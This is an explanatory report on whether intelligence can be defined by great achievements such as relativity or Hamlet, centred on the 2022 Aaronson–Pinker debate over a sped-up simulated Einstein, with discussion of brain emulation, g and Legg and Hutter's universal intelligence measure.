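# Defining intelligence by feats like those of Einstein or Shakespeare, and whether the definition applies to AI

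## What it means to define intelligence by great achievements

Psychologists and computer scientists have never settled on a definition of intelligence. In ordinary talk, people often point instead to someone who plainly had a great deal of it, such as Albert Einstein or William Shakespeare. This habit suggests a definition in which being intelligent means being able to produce feats, which are exceptional intellectual or artistic achievements on the order of general relativity or *Hamlet*. This report calls it the feat definition. Because it concerns only what a thing can do, not what the thing is, it seems to cover computer programs as readily as people. Much of the recent interest in it comes from arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

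*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring held in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Howard Gardner, also a psychologist, defined it as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as the ability to solve hard problems. J. Peterson called it a biological mechanism, which would exclude computers. Legg and Hutter thought the variety was partly superficial, since the same features kept recurring. They combined these features into their own definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". No definition in the collection names a person or a work. Gardner's is the closest to defining intelligence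 by great feats, since *Hamlet* is a product that many cultures value, but it also covers everyday products such as bread.

Capable AI has not brought people closer to agreeing on what intelligence is. In the Harvard Gazette's *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?* (2024), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant calls notions like intelligence almost nonsense and says that even psychologists cannot agree on one definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) finds the same confusion over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability, and asks whether humans are themselves general.

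People agree much more readily on examples of intelligence than on a definition. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, observes that in everyday speech people associate the word with clever people and their accomplishments, such as proving difficult theorems. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares "intelligence" with "strength", a useful shorthand for a bundle of related abilities, and uses Einstein as an example.

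Defining intelligence by a past feat also has the attraction of setting a fixed standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes standards for humanlike intelligence that shift whenever AI improves, whereas discovering general relativity from the physics of 1914 is as hard as it ever was. But people can also use feats to shift the standard. Vastola complains of people who define intelligence as whatever AI cannot yet do, and gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a beautiful symphony as examples of what they demand.

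### The exchange between Aaronson and Pinker

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was about to spend a year at the AI company OpenAI, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, debated this way of defining intelligence on a blog in the summer of 2022. Pinker opened by calling the concept of general intelligence meaningless when applied to AI. He preferred to define intelligence by mechanism, as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most able humans. Instead, he argued that almost anyone would call a program superintelligent if it said whatever Einstein would say while thinking a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that Aaronson had brought in Einstein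 "to procrastinate having to define" the word.

Aaronson's claim is therefore narrower than the feat definition. It concerns superintelligence, and he offers it in place of a definition. The others on his list are the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker himself, whom he includes as a courtesy.

The definition of intelligence that pairs Einstein with Shakespeare should not be attributed to Aaronson. Shakespeare does not appear in either of his 2022 essays on the subject. In *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, Aaronson imagines machines that "write better Shakespeare than Shakespeare", and in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he describes Shakespeare and Einstein as two people with the talent and the luck to fill a niche that history had opened. Neither passage offers a definition of intelligence.

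Aaronson's list already included a writer, Austen, and his 2022 argument would be the same with Shakespeare in her place. But in the talk he also remarks that Shakespeare helped set the standard by which people now judge plays. This poses a difficulty for artistic feats, because there is no independent standard for judging *Hamlet*, whereas astronomers could check Einstein's predictions against their observations.

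### Function, mechanism and substrate

A functional definition identifies a thing by what it does, regardless of its material (the substrate) or its inner workings (the mechanism). By such a definition, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch are both clocks because both keep time and show it. Their mechanisms differ. In the pendulum clock, a falling weight drives a train of gears, and the pendulum lets them advance by a fixed step at each swing. In the watch, a battery keeps a crystal vibrating, usually 32,768 times a second, and a circuit counts the vibrations. The substrate can also change while the mechanism stays the same, as it would if a carpenter cut the pendulum clock's gears from wood instead of brass.

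The feat definition is functional, meaning that intelligence depends on what a system does, whether it runs on neurons or silicon chips. Speakers don't have to accept the definition for that reason. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) points out that they could agree not to call GPT, OpenAI's family of models, intelligent because it runs on silicon, or because it has no body or no long-term memory. Their choice would depend on what they wanted to use the word for.

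The philosopher Feser (2026) disputes the claim that intelligence is "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". He holds that mathematics, language and science flow from intelligence but are not what it consists of. On his view, a definition should give the essence of intelligence, and the feats are only its consequences. A functionalist will answer that some things, such as clocks, have no essence beyond their function, and that intelligence is one of them. Much of the disagreement over the feat definition depends on whether intelligence has an essence beyond what it does.

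### A necessary condition, a sufficient condition or an example

Taken strictly, the feat definition makes the ability to perform feats both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, though people who cite Einstein seldom seem to mean both.

If intelligence requires the ability to achieve such feats, then almost no human is intelligent, and neither is a machine that could run a household but would never have discovered relativity. Vastola gives two reasons for not drawing a line between what is intelligent and what isn't. First, nobody knows where it should go, since recognising a friend's face or standing on one leg takes a great deal of computation, though neither is considered a great achievement. Second, the line would be of little use, because ability comes in small steps. Someone who cannot prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that resisted proof for more than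 three centuries, may be able to prove a special case, solve simpler equations, or at least count. He treats intelligence as a matter of degree and accepts that even single cells have a little.

A sufficient condition is much less demanding, because anything that can perform the feat counts as intelligent and anything that cannot may still be intelligent. Aaronson uses Einstein in this way to argue that the word "superintelligent" has meaning if we can imagine even one machine that would deserve it. But one feat may not show ability in other fields. Pinker objected that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing quantum physics and world government. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people. Such a machine might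 produce a theory on a par with relativity and then fail at something any adult can do. Mateus Araújo, one of Aaronson's readers, answered Pinker that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in all fields, and that relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. That seems a fair reply about superintelligence in physics, but such a machine could still lack the breadth that general intelligence requires.

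More loosely, Einstein's work can serve as an example that fixes what the word "intelligence" refers to, much as a parent teaches "dog" by pointing at dogs. Vastola reports a similar analogy from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that the Wright brothers never had to define flying, and anyone could see that their machines were getting better at it. In his July 2022 sequel, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson similarly calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an instance on seeing one, and he thinks superintelligence qualifies. Pinker likened this to the American judge Potter Stewart's test for pornography, which was that he knew it when he saw it. Pinker thought that, as a criterion for science, Aaronson's test mixes the subjective with the hypothetical.

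Defining intelligence by examples also leaves open which features of the examples matter. People learned the word "gold" from samples, but pyrite, which looks much like the samples, is not gold, because the word refers to a particular metal rather than to anything that looks like it. "Flying", by contrast, applies to both aeroplanes and birds, although they work quite differently. If "intelligence" is like "flying", a machine that matched Einstein's output by very different means would be intelligent. If it is like "gold", the means matter, and the machine might not be intelligent. A person can therefore take Einstein as the model of intelligence and still reject a functional definition of it.

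### Tests, and what intelligence leaves out

A thermometer tests for fever, which is defined as a raised body temperature. The test can be wrong, since a patient who dips the thermometer in hot tea will get a high reading without having a fever. A definition can be unhelpful or far from ordinary usage, but no test result can refute it. Boring's formula about intelligence tests conflates a test with a definition.

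Alan Turing's 1950 proposal is easy to misread as a definition of intelligence. According to an essay in Aeon, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined, so he asked instead whether a machine could behave indistinguishably from a human. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people believe current AI systems have passed Turing's test but still deny that they are intelligent. That position is consistent if the Turing test is only a test, but if it were a definition, any system that passed would be intelligent.

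A feat can also serve as either a test of intelligence or a definition of it. Suppose a program prints the equations of general relativity after copying them from a textbook. Someone who uses the feat as a test can say that the program cheated, but someone who uses it as a definition has to say that copying doesn't count as performing the feat. That answer depends on how the result was produced, which a functional definition was supposed to make unnecessary to consider. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* describes looking inside the system as natural but unproductive without a clear conception of intelligence to guide the search.

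The feat definition does not cover whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences. According to *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, no widely accepted definition or test of consciousness exists. In his 2024 talk, Aaronson similarly distinguishes what AI will be able to do from whether it will ever "truly think". He says people constantly confuse these two questions, although a person can answer yes to either one and no to the other.

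Moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that in European and other traditions, moral status depends on states of mind as well as deeds, and that only a being that feels can suffer certain harms. A machine would not acquire moral status merely by writing a great play. Most people also think that kicking a dog harms it, even though dogs have no such achievements.

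### Relativity, language models and the knowledge cutoff

Relativity is the feat that comes up most often in these arguments. Einstein published the special theory in 1905. Newton's mechanics had assumed that time is the same for everyone and that speeds add, so a ball thrown forward at 10 metres a second on a train moving at 30 passes a bystander at 40. Light did not fit this rule, because the equations of electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell worked out in the 1860s, give it a single speed of about 300,000 kilometres a second without specifying an observer. Einstein kept that speed the same for every observer in steady motion and gave up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. In his theory, a clock moving past an observer at speed *v* runs slow by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. The effect is far too small to notice on a train, but at 87 percent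 of the speed of light the clock runs at about half its normal rate.

Special relativity did not account for gravity. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter and energy curve space and time, and a planet follows the straightest possible path through the curved region. The theory accounted for a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit that astronomers could not explain with Newton's theory. It also predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight, and British expeditions measured the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919.

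Einstein built on earlier work. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) links human achievement in general to the large communities of knowledge that language makes possible. According to Araújo, special relativity needed only Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper. General relativity, he says, needed special relativity, Newton's theory of gravity and differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. If he is right, the materials were available for decades, and relativity is a good test for a machine because a lack of new experiments could not explain its failure.

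The machines in question are mostly language models, programs that produce text by predicting it. Such a program uses a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, to compute how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is in any passage. During training, the developers run the program on an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the words that follow, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. To write, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats. Aaronson and Pinker mainly had in mind GPT-3, an OpenAI model that later models have long since surpassed. Pinker puts its training text at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech.

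An ordinary model's training text ends at a date, called its knowledge cutoff, that falls long after 1915. The text includes many accounts of relativity, so it is no feat for the model to state the theory correctly. A fair test would need a model whose training text ended before Einstein published. Aaronson sets the same condition in his thought experiment, in which a machine given the physics that Einstein had in 1904 would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later.

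## The case for the definition from a simulated Einstein

To answer Pinker, Aaronson needed only one clear example of a superintelligence, and he built it up in stages. Put as numbered steps, Aaronson's argument of June 2022 runs as follows:

1. Imagine a program that says whatever Einstein would say in any given situation.
2. Such a program is possible in principle, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Here Aaronson assumes the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a suitable computer could do it.
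3. If a computer can run the program at all, a faster computer can run it a thousand times faster than Einstein thought.
4. Programmers could do the same for von Neumann, Ramanujan, Austen and others, and let thousands of copies of them work together.
5. These programs would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, and humans would have little left to do but understand their ideas and carry them out. Almost anyone would call them superintelligent.
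6. So there is something that would plainly count as superintelligence, and whether anyone can build it is "merely" an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

Since Aaronson admits he has no principled definition, the argument gives only a sufficient condition for intelligence. A person can accept all six steps and still not know whether to call a machine intelligent if it ran the world's power grids without a fault but never had a new idea in physics.

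The argument is about superintelligence, but it also gives some support to the feat definition. If the program ran at Einstein's own speed, it would say the same things, only later. Slowing down a superintelligent program could hardly make it unintelligent, so anyone who accepts the fifth step has a reason to call the slower program intelligent because of what it can do.

### What a thousandfold speed-up would achieve

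A program running at a thousand times Einstein's speed would do a year of his thinking in just under nine hours. Einstein finished his paper on special relativity in June 1905, so a program that started with the physics of late 1904 would need four or five hours to reach it. The decade from 1905 to 1915, in which he went from special to general relativity, would take under four days. Aaronson's "few hours" and "few days" are Einstein's own working times divided by a thousand. In a year, the program would do a thousand years of thinking, about three times as long as physicists have had Newton's laws.

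Everything outside the computer would seem to slow down by the same factor. The simulated Einstein would wait 500 years for an experiment that took six months. The real Einstein worked out in November 1915 how much the Sun should bend starlight, and astronomers measured the bending in May 1919. For the program, those three and a half years would last 3,500. An hour's conversation with a living physicist would last about six weeks. Aaronson concedes that the waits would be excruciating but points out that the program would never grow old.

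So his estimate of a few days holds only for work that needs no new data. General relativity largely meets that condition. Astronomers had measured the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century, so the program could check its equations against the drift without new observations. Other parts of physics do need new data. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters didn't find it until 2012, after building an accelerator 27 kilometres around. Pinker emphasizes this limit.

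The faster a simulated brain runs, the more work it can do in a day and the longer an experiment seems to take. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a living one writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right, but to the faster brain, a six-month experiment would seem to last half a million years.

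Running more copies of a simulated Einstein would help in a different way from running one faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of the forms superintelligence might take, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. A thousand simulated Einsteins, each running at a thousand times normal speed, would do a million years of work every year. But general relativity built on special relativity, so the copies could not do the later work until one of them had finished the earlier. Copies would help most with problems that divide into separate parts, or where nobody knows which of many approaches will succeed.

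### Recognising a superintelligence

The argument claims both that people would call such a program superintelligent and that such a program could exist. In July 2022, Aaronson separated these claims by distinguishing what is "coherent", meaning that people could recognise it on sight, from what is "physically realizable". A miracle and a perpetual motion machine are coherent in this sense, though presumably neither can exist. He said that a square circle is not even coherent.

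Pinker replied that he would know a square circle if he saw one, since it would have four equal sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could call a square circle a coherent concept that logic prevents from applying to anything. He added that in practice an employee whose boss demanded one by morning would have to ask what the boss wanted. If a square circle can pass the test of recognisability, then passing it does not show that superintelligence is possible, and Aaronson needs a separate argument for that.

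Aaronson also said people would recognise a mind as far above von Neumann's in understanding and insight as von Neumann's was above an average person's. He said he did not mean mere memory or speed of calculation. This standard is harder to apply than the simulated Einstein, because physicists already know what relativity looks like and why it was a great achievement, but nobody has met a mind that far above von Neumann's. James Cross, one of Aaronson's readers, suggested that humans faced with a new kind of thought might be like apes listening to human speech, able to pick up some of it but not most of it.

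Cross's worry is less serious where people can check results without following the reasoning. An astronomer who didn't understand a new theory could still use a telescope to check whether a planet was where the theory predicted. Novels can't be checked this way, and Aaronson proposed a blind jury instead. He imagined literary scholars who grew up in a library that lacked only Jane Austen's books. They would read her novels mixed with a thousand new ones by a simulated Austen, without knowing which were which, and judge the new ones as good or better. Austen's reputation couldn't affect the verdict, but the scholars would still be relying on literary taste they had learned from the rest of the library.

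None of these tests requires anyone to know what the program runs on. The jury can read the novels and the astronomer can look for the planet whether the author is a computer, a person or a group of people. Like Aaronson's standard, the older definition in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) doesn't depend on what the intellect is made of. Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in almost everything, including science, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and Bostrom left open whether it would be conscious.

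### Showing that a machine could do it

Aaronson's argument that a machine could meet the standard does require a view about minds and computers, because it relies on the simulation of Einstein's brain. He says that anyone who wants to reject the second step must agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain uses physics no computer can calculate. Otherwise, they must accept that a superintelligent program is possible in principle.

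This step could rest on a weaker claim than the computational theory of mind, namely that a computer could calculate what Einstein's brain would do. That would be enough because the program only has to say what Einstein would have said. Someone who believes that simulated thinking isn't real thinking, just as a simulated storm isn't wet, could accept this claim. They would then agree that a machine could perform the feat but deny that it was thinking.

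The step also depends on simulating the brain and not just imitating its output. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and calls a model an "emulation" if it matches them by reproducing the causes at work inside the system, down to a chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation in this sense. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

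By the same reasoning, a model of Einstein's letters and early papers might sound like him without being able to develop general relativity. For Aaronson's purposes, the program has to respond to new problems as Einstein would have, so the safest way to guarantee the result is what Zanichelli and colleagues would call an emulation. But the brain that a pathologist removed in 1955 was that of a 76-year-old who knew relativity thoroughly, so a program built from even a perfect scan of it could remember the theory. To discover relativity afresh, the program would have to be built from his brain as it was in 1904. Aaronson regards the missing details of Einstein's brain as irrelevant, and he is right for a claim about what is possible in principle.

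Engineers are still far from simulating a human brain. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram is also not enough for a simulation, because it does not show how strongly each neuron responds to the others.

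Even a fly has proved harder to simulate than it can look. In September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from the fly's senses to its movements, and the maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it worked on one music track and failed on others.

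Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both estimate that simulating a human brain on a computer is a few decades away. The two estimates are not independent, since one author of the 2025 report wrote the Asimov Press essay and another works at the Allen Institute. Aaronson's argument does not depend on when that happens. He never expected engineers to build AI by copying brains, any more than they built aeroplanes by copying birds, and he granted that someone could accept his argument and still think superintelligence was thousands of years away.

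### Einstein-years

The theoretical physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons doubted, in *Einstein-Years*, that one Einstein, however fast, would have enough to contribute to fill a thousand years. Nobody has a machine that produces a thousand Einstein-years of thought, he wrote, but Einstein's own 76 years provide some evidence. After the papers of 1905 and general relativity, Einstein explored what his theory implied and posed problems that deepened the understanding of quantum mechanics. He also spent decades on a unified theory of physics. As far as the blogger knows, that search led nowhere, and he has never seen anyone cite Einstein's work from those years.

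The program would cover the half-century from 1905 to Einstein's death in about 18 days, with his great decade over in the first four. There is no record of what Einstein would have thought during the rest of the year, and the last part of the record that does exist is discouraging.

Aaronson had stipulated an Einstein in peak mental condition, which would answer the objection if age had caused the decline, but the blogger thinks it did not. He says that older physicists, apart from those with dementia, are not much less able than younger ones. In his view, Einstein succeeded because his background, temperament and interests suited particular problems, and eventually he could not solve the problem that interested him most. With a thousand years, he would probably run out of problems that suited him.

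Aaronson considered the possibility that a thousand years of Einstein at his peak, with access to all of modern knowledge, would produce little more than the real Einstein did, but he called this a radical position that nobody should adopt by default. One career is weak evidence for or against it. Operators could also reset a simulated Einstein to his 1905 state whenever he got stuck and give him a different problem. The reset would free him from decades of commitment to one idea, though it would not give him the talents that some other problem required.

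Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the original exchange, held a similar view. He granted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would follow. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin. The likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers. This example shows that speed does not create genius, but Aaronson never claimed that it did. His program had Einstein's talent before it was sped up, and the example does not show that speed would add little to that talent.

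Davis made a stronger point about Austen. He argued that a great novel comes out of a lifetime of experience, so a simulated Austen sped up a thousand times in 1813 might finish *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes but still not be able to write *Emma* next, let alone *Middlemarch*. He also saw very little reason to think that what made Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made Ramanujan exceptional. If so, the geniuses on Aaronson's list had several different abilities that people admire, rather than an abundance of one quality called intelligence.

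### A simulated population of scientists

*Einstein-Years* does not treat its objection as a refutation, because the argument can be made without Einstein. A hundred Einstein-years would not have produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, but a century of work by many physicists did. The paper therefore replaces the single genius with a simulated population of scientists in which new geniuses appear over time. At a thousandfold speed-up, a simulated child would reach the age of 25 in about nine days. Such a system would be much harder to build and cost far more, but the argument only has to show that it is possible. Aaronson likewise answered Davis that he had never meant to rely on a lone genius and that a whole community of great thinkers could run a thousand times faster.

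Simulating a population instead of Einstein alone answers the objection from his later decades, because a population does not depend on one person's interests. Thousands of copies of Einstein would not answer it as well, since they would all start with the same background and tastes. The population would still have to wait for experiments, however, and the Standard Model needed a great many.

Some writers think the argument should have begun with a population. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence has always belonged to groups more than to individuals, and that any explosive growth in AI will come from many interacting agents and people, not from one giant mind. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They also cite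 their own experiments on language models trained to reason at length. These models did better on hard problems when their written reasoning took the form of an argument between several points of view, and encouraging such arguments could improve the results. This is evidence that debate helps a model solve problems, but much weaker evidence that human intelligence has always belonged more to groups than to individuals.

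A population also fits some definitions of superintelligence less well. Bostrom excluded the scientific community from his because it is not an intellect and is worse than a single brain at many things, such as real-time conversation. A simulated community might manage such a conversation, since at a thousand times normal speed its members could confer for a quarter of an hour during a one-second pause. It is less clear whether they would then make up one intellect or only a fast group of separate ones.

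The feat definition raises a similar question. Einstein had help with general relativity, most of all from his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed. If great discoveries belong to communities, a machine that matched them would show that the whole system was intelligent, but not that any single program in it was.

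## The case for defining intelligence by mechanism instead

Aaronson's simulated Einstein may show that some machine would deserve the word "superintelligent", but it does not explain what Einstein had that other physicists lacked. Pinker thinks a definition should explain this by describing how intelligence works, so that people can tell what it can and cannot do. He complains of people who treat intelligence as "whatever Einstein has more of than we do" and then worry about a machine with far more of it. He says Einstein thought by visualising physical scenarios and manipulating equations. Someone who knows this can guess, much better than from a list of his discoveries, that Einstein would do well on problems about trains and falling lifts and perhaps less well on problems that nobody can picture.

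### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Using information, in his sense, means performing computations that reflect how the world works, including logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Because goals often conflict, he takes attaining a goal to mean making the best of several at once.

Whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. In Pinker's example, a basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He argues that no goal is intelligent or stupid in itself, and that no physical system knows every law of its world. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". Engineers will therefore build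 better and better gadgets, and he sees no reason to care whether the best driverless car would also make a good babysitter.

Andrew Gauthier, one of Aaronson's readers, suspected that Pinker was confusing a strategy with the system that produces it. A play that wins under one set of rules may lose under another, but a good coach uses the same ability to read either rule book and choose a suitable play. Another reader, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, pointed out that the same language models were already good at prose and code. People now use a single model for programming, mathematics and translation, so the gadgets have turned out to be less specialised than Pinker's argument suggests. Pinker could answer that one program may contain many mechanisms, as one brain does.

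Most of Pinker's definition of intelligence concerns what a system achieves, although he says he is defining it by mechanism. Only the requirement to use information concerns what happens inside the system. A thermostat and a person who gets up to close a window both use information about temperature to reach a goal, though they work quite differently. Pinker differs from the feat definition mainly in refusing to treat intelligence as a single quantity that Einstein had a large amount of.

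### Pinker's objections to the simulated Einstein

Einstein's political views suggest that brilliance is not a single quantity, since they did not show the brilliance of his physics. Pinker quotes Einstein's claim from the early 1950s that only a world government could prevent mankind from destroying itself, and doubts that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing such pronouncements in seconds. Pinker also says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States, while it alone had nuclear weapons, to bomb the Soviet Union if it would not submit to a world government.

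Aaronson conceded that a faster Einstein might just write a thousand times as many tracts on world government. Joshua Zelinsky, a reader, thought Aaronson had already answered this objection by listing several geniuses with different talents. A committee of them would cover more fields, but it would need a way to decide whom to believe when its members disagreed, a problem another reader raised. A third reader defended Einstein's view of world government as obviously true, arguing that rival nations with nuclear weapons will eventually use them. People can evidently disagree about whether Einstein's political judgement was poor, and it can't be tested by observing an eclipse, as his theory of gravity was.

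Pinker also argued that speed helps little with problems that grow exponentially. Suppose a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether time is the same for everyone. Ten choices allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible theories, and each further choice doubles the number. A searcher who had checked a million theories a second since the Big Bang would have finished all the theories with 78 choices. One a thousand times faster would have finished those with 88, and however long the search has run, that gain in speed adds only about ten choices. Pinker concluded that scientists make progress by searching the tiny region where true theories are likely to lie, and that finding this region requires a mind that is better in ways other than speed.

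Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His program simulated Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before he sped it up. He had avoided imagining a program with better shortcuts than Einstein's because he did not want to assume anything that might be impossible. The reply works, at least for the discoveries that Einstein made. But it also means that the program's discoveries depend mostly on the shortcuts, and Aaronson does not explain in his argument what they are, which was Pinker's original complaint.

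Pinker argued that experimental data accumulate "at a rate set by the world", and that scientists need the data to know which theories to look at next. Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would therefore not speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson had already conceded that experiments involve long waits, but this does little to weaken his position, because waiting for a telescope doesn't make a physicist less intelligent. The point is a bigger problem for the feat definition, which is based on a mind's finished achievements. Someone as able as Einstein who lived in 1700 would not have had Maxwell's equations, and would probably not have discovered relativity.

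In Aaronson's July post, Pinker compared superintelligence to a comic-book superpower. Anyone can list Superman's powers and would recognise them on sight, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath. Steroids make people stronger and faster, but no dose would produce the other powers. Machines already fly and detect X-rays, using a different technology for each. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is a similar list, which people drew up from imagination rather than from an understanding of how things work.

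Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one superpower could provide them all. A general-purpose computer does provide them all, because it follows whatever instructions are in its memory and can often gain a new ability just from new instructions. A single mechanism can therefore produce very different abilities, although Superman's powers have no such mechanism in common. Neither example shows whether the abilities we call intelligence share one.

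Pinker also warned that surpassing people at even one task can be extremely hard. Driving has a simple goal and few controls, yet in 2022 he thought machines were years if not decades from surpassing people at it. Aaronson took this to be a point about timing and answered it by returning to his sceptic, who would have given engineers sound practical advice at the start of a century of work but would have been wrong to call the device incoherent. Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several American cities. Their makers developed them much as Pinker said they would have to, through engineering aimed specifically at driving.

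### The argument from g

Sarah Constantin argued that Pinker's own views committed him to something like general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as remembering strings of digits. Psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number called *g*, which accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly all intelligence tests. Pinker has long defended *g* as a valid statistic. By Aaronson's account, Constantin pointed out that *g* also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. If *g* measures something real, she asked, why should it stop making sense just above the highest level any human has reached?

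Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people but does not explain how any of them think. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine often has a better suspension and sound system too, but the rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending the rating upwards. He thinks *g* probably reflects the general health and efficiency of the brain, which would affect scores on every test.

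Machines do not have this common cause. A person with a superb memory for digits is likely to have a good vocabulary as well. A few lines of code can recall digits far better than any person, but that gives no reason to expect the program to have a vocabulary at all. Pinker remarked that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it had existed since the 1970s, though those old programs could do little else. He thinks it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

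Aaronson replied that evolution had limited the human brain in ways that do not apply to computers. The head has to fit through the birth canal, the body has to carry and feed it, and none of our ancestors needed algebraic number theory to survive. He saw no reason to think humans are anywhere near the limit of what is physically possible. His argument is a good reason to expect that minds better than ours could exist, but a weaker reason to think they would be better in the way that *g* measures, because scores on different tests might not rise and fall together in a mind with a different design.

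### Universal intelligence

Pinker had claimed in June that no logician had ever worked out what general intelligence would consist of. John Lawrence Aspden, one of Aaronson's readers, replied that Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI was not a bad model of an ideal learner. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence on the same mathematics. They started from the informal definition they had drawn from their collection, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It is close to Pinker's, except that he has one goal and one environment where they have a wide range. Their formula is:

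Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent, *π*, can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. The environment, *μ*, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. But if both coins keep landing heads, an intelligent agent will work out that they are biased and change its guess to two.

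*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1 so that no environment can give unlimited reward. The Σ adds up these totals for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and the factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) sets the weight of each.

*K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it, whereas a random string of the same length has no short description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series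 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

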